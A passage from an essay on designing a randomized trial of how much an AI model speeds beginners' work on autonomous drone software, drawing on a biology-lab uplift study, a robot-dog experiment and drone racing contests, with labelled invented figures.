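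A drone assessment could copy much of this. The organizers would recruit people who can write simple programs but have never worked on robots, test their programming, and randomly assign people at each skill level to the two groups. Builders should work alone, because teams of four would need four times as many people for the same number of independent results.

Both groups should also have equal time and tools. For example, each could have 40 hours over two weeks, the same laptops, the same number of drones and the same internet access apart from AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the control group on devices and the network, and forbade study outside the sessions, but four of the group's 76 participants still admitted to occasional AI use. A software task is harder to protect because participants can work on flight code at home with any chatbot, while a cell culture stays in the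 laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns of this after-hours use, of AI-written answers in search results, and of participants sharing what they learn. Keeping the code on site and the groups in separate rooms would reduce all three.

Incentives can also change performance dramatically, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes. Contests pay the winners, which encourages gambles, and most beginners would see no chance of a prize. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. An assessor could pay both groups the same fixed bonus for each completed step.

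The AI Grand Prix asks entrants whether they used generative AI. An assessor needs a fuller log of each builder's hours, practice flights, crashes, searches and prompts to the model. The log can explain a result, but it can't replace the comparison between groups. In the biology trial, participants used anywhere from almost no tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) to 1.4 million, and heavier users were not clearly more likely to succeed at the one task the researchers checked. People who are stuck may ask more questions, so comparing heavy users with light ones could make a helpful model look useless.

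The assessor should also keep the model version the same throughout a trial. Participants in the biology trial got a new OpenAI model on day 28 and a new Anthropic one on day 35, so the result reflects a mixture of model versions. However, a frozen model may be out of date by publication.

With little extra effort, the assessor could add a third group in which the model does the whole task alone, with a person only to plug in cables and replace batteries. Comparing the scores would show whether human builders using the model do at least as well as the model does unaided.

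### Two measures of uplift and an invented example

The first measure is the difference between the groups' success rates on the scored flights:

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the average success rate of builders with the model and *p*₀ that of builders without it. The second measure compares how long builders took:

speed ratio = *T*₀ ÷ *T*₁

*T*₁ is the median time that builders with the model worked before their first success at a step, and *T*₀ is the median for builders without it. Builders who never succeed count as slower than everyone who does. A *T*₀/*T*₁ ratio of 2 means the group with the model succeeded in half the time, and a ratio below 1 means that group took longer.

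The figures in this example are invented. Eighty builders each work for 40 hours, and then each builder's software flies ten scored runs.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | 40 | 40 |
| Scored flights that reached the far platform | 64 of 400 (16%) | 128 of 400 (32%) |
| Scored flights that also returned | 16 of 400 (4%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| Builders who got through one gate during building time | 27 | 35 |
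| Median time to the first gate | 30 hours | 18 hours |
| Builders who reached the platform during building time | 16 | 26 |
| Time by which a quarter of builders had reached it | 34 hours | 22 hours |

The uplift in reaching the platform is 16 percentage points. If flights by the same builder are as correlated as in the earlier sample-size calculation (ρ = 0.3), the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 27 points. The uplift in returning is 5 points, with an interval from about −2 to 12, so we can't tell from the trial whether the model helped with the full flight. Among drones that reached the platform, the return rate was 25 percent without the model and 28 percent with it, so nearly all the gain was in the outbound flight.

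The speed ratio for the first gate is 30 ÷ 18, or 1.7. The platform has no ratio of medians, because only 16 of the 40 builders without the model reached it. The assessor can instead use the time by which a quarter of each group had succeeded, which gives 34 ÷ 22, or 1.5. Comparing only the builders who succeeded would be wrong, because the 26 who succeeded with the model probably include people who would have failed without it, and these people are likely to be slow.

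An assessor should report both success rates alongside the difference. A rise from 2 to 4 percent and a rise from 40 to 80 percent both double the success rate, but the gains are 2 and 40 percentage points. Someone worried about what a single beginner could do may care more about the 4 percent than about the doubling.

### Near the floor in a biology laboratory

The biology trial's main measure was so hard that too few participants succeeded to estimate uplift precisely. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was success in all three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) succeeded. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79. The interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, is consistent with AI cutting the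 success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. A survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The true rates were much lower, so Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, here a rise in the success rate from about 7 to 12 percent. The trial's main result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help.

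The results for single steps were different. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 68.8 percent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference met the standard (P = 0.025). The choice of whom to count changed whether the difference was significant, which is a good reason to make that choice before the results are in. Counting everyone is safer, because the model might affect who gives up.

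The group with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The researchers counted people who never succeeded as if they had taken until the end of the study. This average can be calculated even when fewer than half succeed, so it would also have worked for the far platform in the invented example.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues set one intermediate milestone for each task, but they placed it late, where it did little to separate people who got far from people who barely began. In a further analysis, they split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so an early lead carries through to later steps. Using a model that allowed for this, the researchers estimated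 an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

A drone assessment should therefore set its first milestones low enough that many builders without the model will reach them, and list all the steps in advance. Expert guesses about difficulty are a poor guide. The biology trial's planners overestimated success in the hardest tasks, and cell culture was much easier than they expected. A pilot study with a dozen beginners would cost less than a full trial in which almost no one succeeds.

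The trial's entry task required participants to show that they could measure small amounts of liquid accurately before moving on. So few managed it at first that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day, and they let anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 continue. Hovering could block drone builders in the same way, so the assessor could give working hover software to anyone still stuck after, say, 12 hours and record step 2 as failed for them.

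*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tested its protocol on volunteers, concludes that pursuing statistical power makes no sense in uplift studies. It argues that these studies should describe how AI changes the way people work, since nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them. That is a fair argument against testing eight people for significance. It is less convincing where a developer has promised to act once a model crosses a capability threshold, as Anthropic has, because the developer then needs an estimate and its margin of error. A drone assessment can provide both that estimate and a description of how people worked, which would come from the logs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports of small trials state clearly what the trials had the power to show.

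### A robot dog with and without Claude

Project Fetch had the opposite problem of scale, with only one team in each group. The team with Claude completed one more of the eight tasks and was about twice as fast, but nobody can estimate a margin of error for either result.

The details are more useful to an assessor than the totals. Anthropic reports that Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and getting data from its sensors. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim it found online, dropped the easiest method, and worked without success until the organizers gave it a hint. Claude was less help elsewhere. Once connected to the camera, the team without Claude wrote its control program faster and worked out sooner how to plot the robot's position.

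A drone trial should therefore make connecting the laptop to the drone a separate first step. If the assessor supplied drones already linked to the builders' laptops, the trial could miss the part of the work where a model helps most. The hint also shows why the trial needs a rule for giving help. Helping only the struggling group understates the gap between the groups, so both should get any hint at the same fixed hour and on the same terms.

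Measuring only time can make the better program look like the worse result. The team with Claude took longer to write its control program, but the program showed the operator live video, while the other team's operator had to steer by occasional still pictures. In a drone trial, scored flights partly correct for this because they test what the software can do, however long it took to write. Counting lines of code would not help. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, and Anthropic thinks some of it was a distraction.

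The organizers also included a phase in which both teams steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, and they expected no difference between the teams there. Similarly, a drone trial could have every builder fly a drone through one gate by hand. If one group did far better at this task, the groups probably differed in something other than the model.

The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds and forgot that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer caught the robot in time. Separate netted areas would prevent this. The same team had trained its software to recognize a green ball, and the software struggled when the ball lay on green artificial grass. The assessor should therefore change the floor covering and lighting between practice and scoring, as well as the positions of the gates.

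The follow-up shows how fast a milestone can become too easy. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck on the connection. By June 2026, Anthropic found that a newer model could finish five of them in about 12 minutes and failed only at the last, fetching the ball without human control. A trial that stopped before that task would now mainly measure how quickly people hand the work to the model.

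That last task is a good pattern for a top step because no beginner or model had managed it, but a researcher with more robotics experience had, which showed it was possible. In the drone trial, an experienced builder should complete the return flight before the assessor adopts it as step 5. If the model alone later manages it in most runs, the assessor can add a harder step above it and keep the old ones, so that results from different years stay comparable.

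### Objections to borrowing from contests

Contest results come from selected people who had a lot of time to prepare. DARPA gave SubT's teams about a year to develop their systems before the first circuit, and every team had to demonstrate a baseline level of performance before each event. Even the lowest-scoring team in the final had therefore qualified several times. The drone races screened entrants in similar ways. A scale that separates teams this skilled may place all beginners at the bottom.

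This objection applies to the scores but not to the scoring methods. An assessor can use FLA's camera check on a course that a beginner could finish, as long as a pilot study sets the difficulty. Newer contests also have less specialized entrants. The founders of the Czech team in the AI Grand Prix came from video streaming for games, and Brejlová reports that one founder's 16-year-old son became a full member as pilot and programmer. In *Post-Qualification Contribution*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, two fathers describe entering a robotics contest around their day jobs with coding agents, AI programs that write and run code. They write that code had come to take so little effort to produce that they could try an idea and throw it away. Their experience is consistent with a large uplift, but nobody knows how far they would have got without the agents.

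Another objection is that success in flying through known gates may be a poor guide to flying anywhere else. The KAIST team at A2RL used the gates as landmarks, correcting its drone's drifting position estimate each time the camera saw one. In a forest it would have had no such landmarks. This is the most serious of the objections, and a better gate course can't answer it, but a small transfer test could answer it in part. After the scored runs, staff could fly the same software on a course with cardboard boxes and a doorway in place of gates. Builders would know from the start that such a course was coming but not what it looked like. If the model's uplift were 16 points among gates and zero among boxes, the assessor would learn that the model helps with a familiar kind of task. However, most beginners' drones in both groups would probably fail on the second course, and the test would then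 not show whether the uplift transfers.

Standard hardware also hides part of the difficulty. Drone Champions League's *AI Grand Prix*, the press release for that contest, promises an advantage "gained entirely by developing the best software", which suits a contest. Outside a contest, somebody has to choose, buy and assemble a drone, and a model might or might not help with that. The biology trial similarly left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An assessor can measure some of this hidden difficulty by starting the clock when builders first connect to the drone. But a trial with supplied drones still measures only uplift in writing flight software, and the assessor should describe it that way.

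An AI model may have little to add if beginners can already download most of a flight system. The AI Grand Prix allows open-source code if teams disclose it, and Troha reports that the Georgia Tech team combined existing research and approaches from earlier competitions with its own work.

The control group, which works without the model, should have the same free software as the group with it, so that the difference between them shows what the model adds. A difference close to zero would still be a useful finding. The availability of good free software also doesn't mean that beginners can use it. KAIST's researchers tested six free packages for estimating a drone's position on two public flight recordings. Three did well on both recordings, one failed on one of them, and two failed on both. Choosing the right package and making it work with the rest of the system took an expert team part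 of its limited time, and a model might help a beginner most with this step. Free software does become a problem for the trial if it brings the control group near the top of the scale. If builders without a model succeed in 95 percent of runs, a model can add at most 5 percentage points, so the course has to be harder.

The last objection is that someone with bad intentions could learn from a published report which model most helps beginners, and from detailed logs how to use it. Prompts and working code could reveal a lot about how to write the software, but success rates, numbers of builders and course rules reveal little. Entrants in the AI Grand Prix keep ownership of their code, so a contest can publish times without publishing the software. An assessor could likewise publish success rates and share the logs only with researchers who need to check the analysis.

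Hong and colleagues set a precedent in a more dangerous field by publishing their results in detail after a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had weighed the risks and approved publication. A drone assessor could appoint such a board before the trial and agree with it on what to publish before anyone sees the results. Otherwise an embarrassing result could be withheld on security grounds. If everything stayed secret, outsiders also couldn't check whether a developer's claim of little or no uplift came from a sound trial or from one with eight participants.

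### What to borrow, change and avoid

| Element | Precedent | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drones with fixed sensors | A2RL, AI Grand Prix | Borrow | Differences in score then come mainly from the software |
| One mission file for everyone | FLA | Borrow | Extra information in one group would look like uplift |
| Arrival check by three cameras | FLA | Borrow | The score doesn't depend on the drone's own position estimate |
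| Separate scores for reaching the goal and returning | FLA | Borrow | Shows which part of the flight the model helped with |
| Software handed in before scored runs on unseen layouts | SubT Virtual Competition | Borrow | Builders can't tune to the course or learn from one another's runs |
| Capped reports of objects | SubT | Change: printed markers, with points for each drone alone | Beginners earn partial credit, and no other robot can earn it for them |
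| Courses of rising difficulty | FLA | Change: offer all the steps every time | Results from different years stay comparable |
| Disclosure of AI use | AI Grand Prix | Change: assign the model at random and log its use | Builders who choose AI differ from those who don't |
| Intermediate milestones | Hong and colleagues | Change: start earlier, and fix all the steps in advance | Late milestones leave most beginners at zero |
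| Hints for a stuck team | Project Fetch | Change: same hint at a fixed hour for both groups | Help for one group alone hides part of the uplift |
| Human pilots on the course | FLA, Swift races | Change: use a few ordinary pilots to check the course | The group without the model is the baseline for uplift |
| Fastest time counts | A2RL time trial | Avoid | Rewards extra attempts and hides crashes |
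| Average speed of successful runs only | FLA | Avoid | A reckless builder can outscore a reliable one |
| Several builders' drones in the air together | A2RL multi-drone race | Avoid | One builder's crash lowers another's score |
| One score for a mixed team of robots | SubT | Avoid | Says little about the drone's own flight |
| Demonstrations without counts of attempts | OFFSET | Avoid | One success looks the same whether it is typical or rare |
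| Ten clean runs as the pass mark | NIST, DECISIVE | Avoid for beginners | Both groups would score zero |
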